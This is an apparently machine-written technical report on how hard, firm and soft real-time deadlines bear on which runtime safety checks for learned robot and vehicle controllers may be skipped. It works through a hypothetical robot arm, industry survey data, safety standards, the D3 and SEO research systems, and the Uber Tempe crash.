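# Hard and Soft Real-Time Deadlines as a Guide to Which Safety Checks on AI Controllers May Be Skipped

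## Deadlines, learned controllers and runtime checks

A real-time computer system must produce correct results and produce them on time. Examples include the controller behind a car's brake pedal and the software that keeps an aircraft level. Engineers give each computation a deadline, and they commonly call it hard if the system must meet it every time and soft if the system may sometimes miss it.

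Some of these machines now run under a learned controller, a trained model whose outputs drive the machine. In robotics this is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Nobody can show in advance that such a model will behave well in every situation, so engineers add runtime checks, computations that test during operation whether the controller's inputs, state or commands are safe.

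Safety checks take computing time, and the model takes a great deal of it. If the model runs late, the next command may be due before a check has finished. Before anyone switches the machine on, someone therefore has to write a skip rule that specifies which checks the software may omit, when, how often, and what happens instead. Engineers have used "hard" and "soft" in several senses, so the effect of a rule that allows the software to omit soft checks but never hard ones depends on which sense is meant.

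### The vocabulary of deadlines

Liu's textbook *Real-Time Systems* (2000) calls each unit of work that a computer schedules and runs a job. One calculation of a motor command is a job, and so is one run of a safety check. In her example, a computer controls several furnaces and recomputes the flow of fuel, air and coolant every 100 ms, an interval called the period. A job's release time is the instant it becomes ready to run. If the first job's release time is 20 ms, the next two are released at 120 ms and 220 ms.

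The deadline is the time by which a job must deliver its result. In the furnace case, it might be the release of the next job, 100 ms later, or the designer might want an answer within 50 ms. The period and the deadline are therefore separate choices, although people often set them equal. The response time runs from release to completion and includes any time the job spends waiting for a processor. A check that needs 3 ms of computing can easily have a response time of 40 ms if the learned model is occupying the processor.

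Jitter is the variation in response time from one job to the next. Liu notes that finishing a hard job early may bring no advantage, and that designers sometimes delay such jobs on purpose to keep jitter small. A controller that is always 40 ms behind the world is easier to design for than one that is sometimes 10 ms behind and sometimes 45 ms.

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a computation can take on given hardware. Schirmeier (2026), in *Real-Time Scheduling*, a lecture at TU Dresden, lists inputs, the state of the hardware at the start, interrupts and power management among the reasons a program's running time varies. Because of this variation, the WCET may be well above the longest time an engineer observes, even over ten thousand runs. To guarantee a deadline, the engineer needs an estimate at or above the WCET, preferably not far above. On modern processors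 even a perfect estimate can be awkward to use. According to Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, the WCET may be orders of magnitude larger than the average while occurring very rarely. Reserving time for the worst case therefore leaves the processor idle most of the time. If the designer reserves only enough for the average, the work will occasionally not fit, and this creates the wish to skip a check.

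### Five kinds of check, and a robot arm

Runtime checks differ greatly in how much computation they need. Command limits need the least. The software compares each number in a command with a fixed bound, such as a joint's maximum allowed speed or the edge of the region the hand may enter. This takes the same few dozen comparisons every time, so the running time is very short and hardly varies.

A watchdog timer is a countdown, often in separate hardware, that the control program must restart every period. If the program hangs or overruns, the countdown reaches zero and triggers a stop. The timer uses almost none of the main processor's time. It checks only timing, so it won't catch a dangerous command that arrives on time.

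A safety filter looks at the command itself, and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. If $u_m$ is the model's command and $S(x)$ is the set of commands that are safe when the machine is in state $x$, the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in S(x)} \lVert u - u_m \rVert^2 .$$

When $u_m$ is already in the safe set, the filter returns it unchanged. The set might contain, for example, every command that leaves the arm room to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The filter needs a mathematical description of the arm and the position of each obstacle, and it relies on a numerical solver whose number of steps may vary.

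A detector of unfamiliar inputs examines the model's input rather than its command. One common design runs the camera image through a neural network and measures how far the resulting internal features lie from those of the training images. It raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a threshold, because the model is then working outside the conditions it was trained on. The check takes at least as long as running part of a neural network, unless the detector can reuse features the controller has already computed.

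The slowest check is a second large model acting as a judge. A vision-language model receives an image of the scene and a question, such as whether a person's hand is within reach of the gripper, and writes an answer. It can detect dangers that nobody has written into a formula. But it is slow because it generates its answer one token at a time, and longer answers take longer.

A hypothetical robot arm that sorts objects on a table beside a human worker illustrates how these compete for time. A VLA model controls the arm at 20 Hz, which gives a period of 50 ms. In the simplest arrangement, the model runs once per period and returns one command. All the times below are made-up round numbers.

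| Computation | Time | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the camera and sending the command | 5 ms | every period |
| VLA model | usually 30 ms, sometimes 40 ms or more | every period |
| Command limits | under 0.1 ms | before the command goes out |
| Watchdog timer | none on the main processor | separate hardware |
| Safety filter | 3 ms | before the command goes out |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | 8 ms | before the command goes out |
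| Vision-language judge | 900 ms | alongside, on a second processor |

The command limits, the filter and the detector are blocking checks here, which must return a result before the arm carries out the command. The judge takes 900 ms, or 18 periods, which is too slow for a blocking check. It is instead a non-blocking check, which runs alongside and raises an alarm afterwards.

On an ordinary cycle, the computations run one after another and take 5 + 30 + 3 + 8 = 46 ms, which is within the 50 ms deadline. When the model takes 40 ms instead of 30, the total is 56 ms and the command is 6 ms late. Without the 8 ms detector, the total would be 48 ms and the command would be on time. Anyone watching the arm miss its deadline will be tempted to drop the detector whenever the model is slow.

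A command sent late can also be wrong. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing while the computer works, so a target that was right when the camera took its picture can be out of date when the arm moves. One remedy they describe is for the robot to carry out earlier actions while the model computes the next ones. It can do this with VLA models that return an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from one call. The designer must then decide when a new observation should override the old sequence. Lateness is also hard to recognise after the fact. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and an investigator cannot tell which from the missed grasp alone.

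### Three meanings of "hard"

Under the most familiar definition, a deadline is hard if missing it is a fatal fault, as when a late command to stop a train leads to a collision, and soft if a few misses do no serious harm. Liu objects that this merely turns the problem into "how serious is serious". In *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, Florida State University course notes that follow her book, T. P. Baker replies that a deadline is hard if we dislike the prospect of a miss enough to pay for preventing it. This definition makes hardness depend partly on the budget.

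Engineers also cannot tell from the software alone what a missed deadline will do, a difficulty that matters more for robots. Lipari and Palopoli explain that when a control job is late, the actuators reuse the previous command, which is still in the buffer. One repetition may make no visible difference, but frequent or consecutive repetitions may make the machine unstable. The outcome depends on the control method, the sampling period and the physics of the machine, so an engineer has to analyse all three before calling the deadline hard or soft.

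In another standard textbook, Hermann Kopetz sorts deadlines by what a late result is worth, a scheme Schirmeier was still teaching in April 2026. If the result is useful even after the deadline, the deadline is soft. If it is useless, the deadline is firm. If a miss is potentially catastrophic, the deadline is hard. The scheme therefore uses two measures, since usefulness separates soft deadlines from firm ones and the consequence of a miss identifies the hard ones. Some authors have tried to use usefulness alone, by drawing a curve of a result's value against its lateness. The value falls gently for a soft deadline and abruptly for a hard one, perhaps to below zero. Liu thinks this is less rigorous than it looks, because there is often no natural choice of curve and whichever one the designer picks is difficult to validate. Baker's notes criticize the approach more harshly, as having "no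 demonstrated relation to anything in practice".

Liu's own definition uses neither measure. She calls a deadline hard if the user requires validation that the system always meets it, either by a provably correct procedure or by exhaustive simulation and testing. A deadline is soft if the user wants no such validation or will accept a statistical demonstration. A hard constraint can therefore permit some misses, provided the system is validated to stay within the permitted limit. One of her examples is a rule that at most one in five consecutive control computations may take longer than 50 ms. Engineers now call this kind of rule weakly hard.

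Suppose a detector for the arm would deliver its result 6 ms late. The same check, with the same running time, can have a hard or soft deadline depending on which definition the engineer uses. If the definition is based on the consequences of lateness, the deadline is hard when the worker's hand may be in the way and probably soft when the arm is behind a fence sorting empty boxes. If it is based on the value of a late result, the deadline is soft in both cases, because an unfamiliar image will most likely be followed by another, so a late warning is still useful. Under Liu's test, the deadline is whichever kind the customer demanded.

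Liu's definition is least helpful when someone starts writing a skip rule, because it makes the reasoning circular: the software may skip any check that nobody has asked the designer to prove will finish on time. The definition is more useful once the designer has decided that skipping a check would be dangerous and wants to know what evidence that decision calls for. Liu also puts the burden of proof on the designer. Where safety is at stake, the designer must either prove that a few missed deadlines will do no harm or treat every deadline as one the system must meet, even if that is stricter than necessary.

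Erickson and Anderson, in *Soft Real-Time Scheduling*, observe that soft systems may "sometimes" miss deadlines, and that researchers have defined "sometimes" in several ways. For example, a definition might limit how many jobs are late or how late any one job can be, and a system that meets one limit can fail the other.

Below, "hard", "firm" and "soft" have roughly the meanings Kopetz gives them. A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the system. It is firm if a late result is worthless but the machine survives a rare miss, and soft if a late result still has some value.

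A "hard" label on an existing system is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Lipari and Palopoli explain that researchers concentrate on hard deadlines largely because they allow a division of labour. When every deadline is absolute, a scheduling expert can verify the system from a few numbers, such as periods and worst-case execution times, without knowing anything about the application. Liu notes that designers of complicated systems, such as satellite navigation, insist on meeting every deadline because they cannot predict what a miss would do. Both practices are sensible, but they mean that some deadlines are labelled hard for the convenience of the analysis.

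### What engineers report about missed deadlines

*A Comprehensive Survey of Industry Practice in Real-time Systems*, by Akesson, Nasri and colleagues, is the best evidence on how working engineers treat deadlines. From December 2019 to April 2020, they surveyed 120 practitioners with an anonymous online questionnaire of 32 questions, and asked each to answer with one particular system in mind. Three quarters of those systems had some safety-critical part.

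The sample is not random, because no list of real-time engineers exists to draw from. The researchers invited 114 of their own industry contacts, asked them to pass the invitation on, and had 20 academics do the same in other regions. Of the 120 people who started, 97 finished, and about 100 answered the questions on timing. Two thirds worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. Akesson and colleagues limit their conclusions to practitioners with direct or second-hand links to academic real-time research, who presumably know the textbook definitions better than most. None of the questions concerned learned controllers.

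Of the respondents, 54% reported hard constraints in their systems, 62% reported firm ones and 67% reported soft ones. The questionnaire defined a hard constraint as one whose violation counts as a system failure, as this report does, but it defined a firm constraint only as one whose violation is highly undesirable. Most systems (62%) had at least two kinds of constraint, which is a good reason to classify each deadline separately instead of the machine as a whole. In avionics, 79% of respondents reported hard constraints, compared with 56% in automotive and 27% in consumer electronics. Even among respondents whose systems had safety-critical components, only 64% reported hard constraints.

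Akesson and colleagues then asked how often the most time-critical functions could miss a deadline without causing a system failure. Only 15% answered "never", 45% could tolerate some misses (including 20% who could tolerate more than one in a hundred), and 35% did not know. Yet 54% had just reported hard constraints. Even if every respondent who did not know had a system that can never miss a deadline, the total would be only 50%. At least a few respondents, and probably many more, therefore call deadlines "hard" when their systems can miss them without failing.

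The pattern for consecutive misses is similar. If such a run of misses would not recur for a very long time, 22% of respondents could accept no miss at all, 10% could accept one, 13% between two and four, and 11% five or more, while 40% did not know. On the robot arm, two to four missed periods in a row would mean 100 to 200 ms without a fresh command. Excluding those who did not know, 24 of 57 respondents could tolerate two or more consecutive misses. The 95% confidence interval is 29% to 55%, so the true share is quite uncertain even for the well-connected population that the survey represents.

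| Reaction to a missed deadline (respondents could choose several) | Share |
|---|---|
| Report it and continue | 45% |
| Switch to a degraded or safe mode | 40% |
| Restart the late tasks | 30% |
| Reboot the system | 30% |
| Abort the late tasks | 20% |
| Do nothing | 10% |
| "This case never happens" | 7% |

Rebooting after a missed deadline was much more common in systems with safety-critical components (36%, against 8% in other systems), and doing nothing was less common (6% against 21%). Sixty-eight percent of respondents used watchdog timers or other runtime monitors. So most of these engineers plan for missed deadlines, including many who officially do not allow them. Lipari and Palopoli recommend this even for systems that have passed a formal timing analysis, because the analysis may have left something out or the hardware may fail.

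The "don't know" answers are the survey's most troubling result for a skip rule. A rule that lets software occasionally omit a check depends on knowing how many omissions the machine can tolerate, and between a third and two fifths of these engineers could not give the corresponding figure for the most time-critical functions of a system they had chosen themselves.

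## How soon each check must answer

An engineer can work out how late a check may be from facts outside the software: how far away the danger is, how fast it is approaching and how quickly the machine can stop. The calculation runs backwards from the moment of harm. Let $T_{harm}$ be the time from the start of a dangerous situation until someone could be hurt, and $T_{safe}$ the time the machine needs to reach a safe state after receiving the command. The time left for detecting the danger and deciding what to do is

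$$T_{check} = T_{harm} - T_{safe}.$$

All the waiting, sensing, computing and communication has to fit into $T_{check}$. If $T_{check}$ is zero or negative, no check is fast enough, and the designer has to change the machine or the way it moves.

### The same calculation in two safety standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term process safety time for $T_{harm}$. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industry body EEMUA, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. The whole interval counts because a fault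 may occur just after one test and go unnoticed until the next.

The equivalent in ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Within that interval, the vehicle must detect the fault, confirm that it is real and reach a safe state (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

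Both standards measure the deadline from when a fault occurs. A learned controller can create a danger while every component works as designed, for instance by steering the arm towards a hand it has mistaken for a box. For such a controller, it makes more sense to measure the deadline from when the dangerous situation begins.

The end of the interval is harder to determine. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 calls on engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event began. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors. They inject a fault, measure how long the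 score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but other people can then see and dispute it.

$T_{safe}$ can also be longer than it looks. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops, but a car stopped in the middle of a motorway may not be. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a car that must switch to a backup driving function instead of turning itself off. Choosing between the two functions and completing the switch must both fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. Anyone relying on a fallback controller therefore has to subtract the switching time from that interval to find the time left for the checks.

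### The arm at three speeds

Suppose a worker's hand is 0.30 m from the robot arm when the hazard arises, and the arm needs 100 ms to stop. At a closing speed of 1.0 m/s, contact is 300 ms away, so 200 ms remain for detection and decision. The same check, running on the same software, has only 100 ms at 1.5 m/s and 50 ms at 2.0 m/s.

The arm's camera takes an image every 50 ms. If the hazard appears just after one image, the camera does not capture it until the next, so up to 50 ms can pass before any check can begin.

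| Closing speed | Time to contact | Left after the 100 ms stop | Left after waiting for the next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 300 ms | 200 ms | 150 ms |
| 1.5 m/s | 200 ms | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| 2.0 m/s | 150 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms |

The arm normally takes 46 ms from image to command, and 56 ms when the VLA model is slow. At 1.0 m/s, even the slow cycle finishes 94 ms before the deadline. At 1.5 m/s, the normal cycle finishes 4 ms before the deadline and the slow one 6 ms after it. At 2.0 m/s, even the normal cycle misses the deadline.

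The designer's 50 ms deadline for the control loop matches the deadline set by the hazard at only one of these speeds. At 1.0 m/s the loop can miss its deadline without endangering the hand. At 2.0 m/s the hand can be hit even if the loop meets every deadline.

These figures are rough. They are pessimistic in treating the arm as moving at full speed until it stops, but optimistic in giving a fast arm the same stopping time as a slow one. The worker may also be moving. Machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, according to Analog Devices, so if a person walks towards an arm moving at only 0.4 m/s, the gap closes at 2.0 m/s.

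Robot engineers often run the calculation the other way, taking the response time as given and working out a protective separation distance, which a laser scanner then monitors. A 50 ms wait, a slow 56 ms cycle and a 100 ms stop add up to 206 ms, so the arm needs a gap of at least 0.41 m at a closing speed of 2.0 m/s. The vision-language judge takes 900 ms per image. If it examines one image at a time, it may take 1.8 s to report a hazard, because it must first finish the previous image. Adding the stop gives 1.9 s, which requires a gap of 1.9 m at a closing speed of 1.0 m/s. The judge cannot protect a worker standing at the table unless the arm moves very slowly.

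Slowing down is often the easiest way to gain time for the checks. At 0.5 m/s, the 0.30 m gap leaves 500 ms instead of 200 ms.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

A single fixed deadline for the arm would have to be short enough for the fastest approach the designer expects, so most of the time it would be stricter than necessary. Self-driving cars have the same problem. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recalculates the deadline while the car is driving.

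The researchers began with a test on a real vehicle, in which a replica of a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. They compared a fast object detector, which could recognise the pedestrian from 40 m, with a slower, more accurate one that could do so from 72 m. For each detector, they calculated the stopping distance, which is the distance the car covers while the detector is working plus its braking distance. Kalra's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a speed between the two speeds in the original paper.

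| Speed | Stopping distance, fast detector (range 40 m) | Stopping distance, accurate detector (range 72 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 7.66 m | 11.14 m |
| 12 m/s | 21.89 m | 27.87 m |
| 17 m/s | 43.43 m | 51.89 m |

Gog and colleagues conclude that a car travelling at 7 m/s must use the fast detector if the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. Their figures don't quite support this, since the car would also stop with the accurate detector, with 0.86 m to spare. The comparison at 17 m/s is more convincing. With the fast detector, the car needs 43.43 m to stop, but the pedestrian is detected only 40 m away, so the car hits the pedestrian. The accurate detector increases the stopping distance to 51.89 m but detects the pedestrian 72 m away, so the car stops in time.

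The distances imply that the accurate detector takes about half a second longer to answer at every speed, yet it is the safer choice at 17 m/s because it detects the pedestrian much earlier and so has more time. An engineer who simply gave the checks less time as the car went faster would choose the wrong detector here.

In D3 (Dynamic Deadline-Driven), a deadline policy uses information about the scene, such as the distance to obstacles, to calculate a deadline for the whole process from sensor reading to driving command. It then divides the time among the components. A component with little time can switch to a faster model, or run a fast and a slow model in parallel and use the slow model's answer only if it arrives in time.

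D3 treats a missed deadline as an exception, an event that interrupts normal execution and starts a routine to handle it. When the route planner is late, for example, the routine can release the previous plan, adjusted for the car's new position. The software then either aborts the late computation or lets it finish in the background for use in the next cycle. Later components are notified of the miss and can start with incomplete inputs. If the software misses several deadlines, or the policy misses its own, the car can enter a backup mode and brake or pull over.

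One of the programming examples is in effect a skip rule. If traffic-light information is more than 30 ms late, the planner goes ahead using obstacles alone. Gog and colleagues include it to show how to program such an instruction and don't argue that it is safe. A plan that arrives on time but ignores a red light could be worse than a late one. They also found that the exception routines cut missed end-to-end deadlines from 0.6% to zero over 50 km of simulated driving, but this result calls for the same caution because anything the routine releases in time counts as meeting the deadline.

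Their main experiment was also a simulated 50 km drive through deliberately difficult traffic. The policy estimated the car's stopping distance from its speed and reaction time, and shortened the deadline when the car would end up close to other road users.

| How the software scheduled its work | Collisions in 50 km |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals, based on worst-case execution times | 78 |
| Each component starts when its inputs arrive | 36 |
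| Best fixed deadline, with exception routines | 34 |
| Deadlines that change with the scene | 25 |

The fall from 78 to 25 collisions is the 68% reduction that Gog and colleagues report in their abstract. The best fixed deadline accounts for 44 of the 53 avoided collisions. Changing the deadline with the scene avoided another nine, which cut the remaining 34 by 26%. That is a useful gain, especially because the researchers compared against the fixed deadline that performed best on the drive. But 25 collisions in 50 km is far from a demonstration of safety, and the system adapted only the detector, not the other components.

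Two scenarios show why no single deadline did best. In one, a person stepped out from behind a truck in front of a car travelling at 12 m/s. The car avoided the collision with a 200 ms deadline but not with longer ones. A 125 ms deadline also failed, because the car then had to use a detector that detected the person at 12 m instead of 20 m. At 13 m/s the car hit the person under every setting, including D3's. In the other scenario, the car had to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam, and the slower, more accurate settings did better.

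Later work made it easier for such a system to meet its deadlines. Loading a new neural network can take up to 14 times as long as running it, so a car that switched to a faster detector in an emergency could lose more time than it saved. Kalra's thesis describes SuperServe, which stores many versions inside one network with shared weights and switches between them in under a millisecond. Another system in the thesis, DAGSched, plans which processors run which computations, and Kalra also examined cars that use cloud computing over a mobile network. These tools help a car meet a deadline once someone has chosen it. Someone writing a skip rule most needs a good policy for setting deadlines, and Gog and colleagues left the design of such policies to others.

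### How long a safe verdict stays valid

Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023), in *SEO*, also derived changing deadlines, but to save energy by running some of a self-driving car's neural networks less often. They define the safety expiration time as how long the car can keep applying its current command before it enters an unsafe state. For a car heading towards an obstacle, this is the time until it reaches a safety boundary drawn around the obstacle.

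The car's models fall into two groups. Those that give the safety filter information about the car's surroundings always run at full rate. The filter doesn't use the others, so the software may switch them off for a while or send their work to a nearby server, provided that each runs again before the safety expiration time is up. If that time covers four periods, a model that normally runs every period can skip three but must run in the fourth. If it covers only one, the model must run every period.

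If "safe" means that the robot arm still has room to brake, the safety expiration time at 1.0 m/s is 200 ms, or four control periods. A check outside the filter could then be skipped for three periods at 1.0 m/s, one at 1.5 m/s, and none at 2.0 m/s. This is much closer to a usable skip rule than a permanent "soft" label is, because it allows fewer skips as the danger increases.

In a driving simulator, the average safety expiration time fell from 3.67 periods on an empty road to 1.92 with four obstacles. The energy saved by switching models off also fell, from 43% to 12%. The safety filter lengthened the time with four obstacles to 2.53 periods by keeping the car further from them.

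Odema and colleagues averaged most of their results over 25 collision-free runs, so the experiment measured how much energy the method saves but not whether resting the models makes collisions more likely. They also took obstacle positions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them. The safety expiration time assumes that the obstacle stays still, but a worker's hand moves. Once the software has calculated this time, it doesn't recalculate it until the interval ends, even if a new obstacle appears. The filter still runs every period and can react, but the resting models stay off.

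It can be hard to decide which group a check belongs to. The arm's detector of unfamiliar inputs belongs with the models that always run if the filter uses the same camera images to find the worker's hand. A problem with those images could make the filter's answer wrong, and the detector is the check that would reveal the problem. Otherwise, the detector seems to be a good candidate for resting, since the filter never uses its output.

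### A second of deliberate delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

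| Time before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.7 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
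| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and a 1-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software spent most of the time recognising the danger. Whenever it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph, and at that speed it covered 42 m in 2.1 s. Radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, so the software had about 3.5 s to recognise the emergency and begin braking, but it took 4.4 s.

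The car then held back emergency braking for one of the remaining 1.2 seconds, a delay Uber called action suppression. Its engineers had programmed the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began.

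The delay did not cause the death on its own. By the time it began, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had designed the system not to brake at full strength when doing so would only soften an impact. Without the delay, the same design would have sounded the alert and begun the gentle slowdown a second earlier. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

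The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Police determined that it could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, a stop from 43.2 mph takes about 21 m, and the point of impact was about 22 m away when the delay began. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but much more slowly. Volvo, the manufacturer, had also fitted automatic emergency braking, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three.

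After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

To avoid reacting to false alarms, many safety systems wait for confirmation before they act. This wait must fit within $T_{check}$. Suppose the arm's designer requires two alarms in a row before an emergency stop, which adds one 50 ms period. On an ordinary cycle, the worst-case time from the appearance of the hand to the stop command rises from 96 ms to 146 ms. That is acceptable at 1.0 m/s, where the hazard allows 200 ms. At 1.5 m/s it allows only 100 ms, so in the worst case the arm would hit the worker before it stopped.

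## Sorting checks by what happens when no answer arrives

If a check has a deadline, someone has to decide what the machine does when no verdict arrives in time. That decision matters more for a skip rule than whether the deadline is labelled "hard" or "soft". Two cars may run the same check with the same deadline, but missing it has very different consequences if one car waits at the junction for the verdict and the other drives on without it.

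### Late, missing and wrong verdicts

Engineers use "missed deadline" for events that need different remedies. The arm's safety filter may finish 6 ms late, or it may never start because a rule dropped it or the program crashed. A wrong verdict that arrives on time is a separate failure, but the rush to meet a deadline can cause it, for instance when a car switches to a faster, less accurate detector and overlooks a pedestrian.

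*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides general definitions for such failures, and slides by Laprie list their types. A wrong verdict is a content failure and a late one is a late timing failure. A check that never runs is closest to a halt failure. The slides also distinguish signalled failures from unsignalled ones, which matters for any check the software may skip. Suppose the detector of unfamiliar inputs writes its verdict to a place in memory, and the control program reads it before sending each command. If the detector doesn't run, the memory still holds "safe" from the previous period, and the program sends the command as if the detector had approved it. Preventing this takes little extra work. The detector stores the time of the image with each verdict, and the program rejects any verdict with an old time.

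Real accidents and near misses have involved both missing and wrong verdicts. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was inactive, so its check was missing. A remote human assistant gave a wrong verdict in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

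The car had waited for the check and received a verdict before it moved, so a log of missed deadlines would record a success. The log might also have no entry for a check that the software never started. Anyone who judges a skip rule by such a log therefore needs separate counts of late, missing and wrong verdicts.

### Blocking and non-blocking checks

If the software sends the command at the deadline regardless, a blocking check that finishes 6 ms later cannot stop that command. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, that a safety measure that adds delay may make a correct decision ineffective when milliseconds count. A late "unsafe" result can still stop the arm in the next period, but the check is then working as a non-blocking one, and the designer needs to know whether it is fast enough for that role.

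The deadline of a non-blocking check depends on how long the situation stays recoverable. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes two monitors that look suited to running as non-blocking checks. One detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive action chunks where they overlap in time. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. If a robot has spent ten seconds failing to close a box, an alarm that comes one second late is nearly as useful as one that comes on time, because a person or a recovery routine can still take over. If the robot is about to crush the box, the same delay makes the alarm useless. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

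### The value of a verdict over time

The value curves that Liu distrusts, called time-utility functions, make this idea precise. *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems* (Jensen, Locke and Tokuda, 1985) introduced them to the research literature as "time/value functions". According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Jensen had already designed a scheduler based on them for a radar, but it was never put into use on that radar.

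In this scheme, a traditional hard deadline at time $t_d$ is a step:

$$U(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le t_d \\ 0 & \text{if } t > t_d \end{cases}$$

Here $U(t)$ is the value of a result that arrives at time $t$. The step is one of many possible shapes. *Time/Utility Functions*, an online introduction, describes results that keep some positive value after the deadline and others whose value becomes negative. A line that falls from the start means the result is needed as soon as possible. A rising line suits a search that improves the longer it runs, and a flat line means that timing doesn't matter. Strictly, the step above is a firm deadline in Kopetz's scheme, and the curve for a hard deadline would drop far below zero.

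The same introduction criticizes treating every overdue computation as failed and terminating it. A deadline specifies a time, and the consequences of missing it depend on the application. The criticism also holds for safety checks, since software that terminates the arm's detector at 50 ms discards a warning that would have been useful 8 ms later.

The functions were also meant to guide scheduling. The scheduler adds up the expected value of each computation and chooses the order with the largest total, which can leave out an essential safety check. Suppose the VLA model takes 37 ms, leaving 8 ms of the period for checks. The filter needs 3 ms and the detector needs 8 ms, so only one fits. If the designer has assigned a value of 5 to an on-time filter result and 6 to an on-time detector result, the scheduler runs the detector, and the arm carries out a command that the filter has not examined.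 If the designer changes the 5 to a 7, the scheduler runs the filter instead. Liu's objection to such curves is serious here, because an arbitrary number decides whether the filter runs. An essential check should be a fixed requirement that the scheduler cannot drop in favor of other work, and values should be used only to rank the remaining work.

The designer also has to choose what the machine does without a verdict before drawing a check's curve, because that choice determines what a late verdict is worth. If a car waits at a junction until a check finishes, a late "safe" still has value because it allows the car to move. If the car instead drives on at the deadline, the same verdict is worthless for that crossing.

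### A verdict or a default action by time D

A default action is what the machine does when a check has given no verdict by its deadline. If the machine has a safe one, the check itself doesn't need to meet a hard deadline. The argument runs as follows:

1. A check protects people only by changing what the machine does.
2. A default action is safe if the machine can start it from its present state without hurting anyone, whatever the check would have found.
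3. If the machine starts such an action by time $D$, nobody gets hurt for lack of a verdict.
4. The requirement that must always hold is therefore "a verdict or the default action by time $D$".
5. The check may be late. A miss costs some work, but it doesn't endanger anyone.

If no verdict arrives in time, the arm could withhold the command and brake by default. A hand may go unseen for up to 50 ms until the next image, and within 50 ms of that image the arm either has an approved command or has begun to brake. Braking therefore starts within 100 ms even if the model is slow, provided that any verdict the arm does receive is correct. At 1.5 m/s, 100 ms is the longest safe delay, so a prudent designer would cap the speed slightly lower. Without this default, a slow cycle could take 106 ms, and a model that hung might never send another command.

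The hard deadline now applies to the timer and the brakes, which are far easier to guarantee than a neural network. The watchdog can serve as the timer if the program restarts it only after every blocking check has approved the command. An ordinary watchdog, which the program restarts whenever it completes a loop, would not detect a missing verdict.

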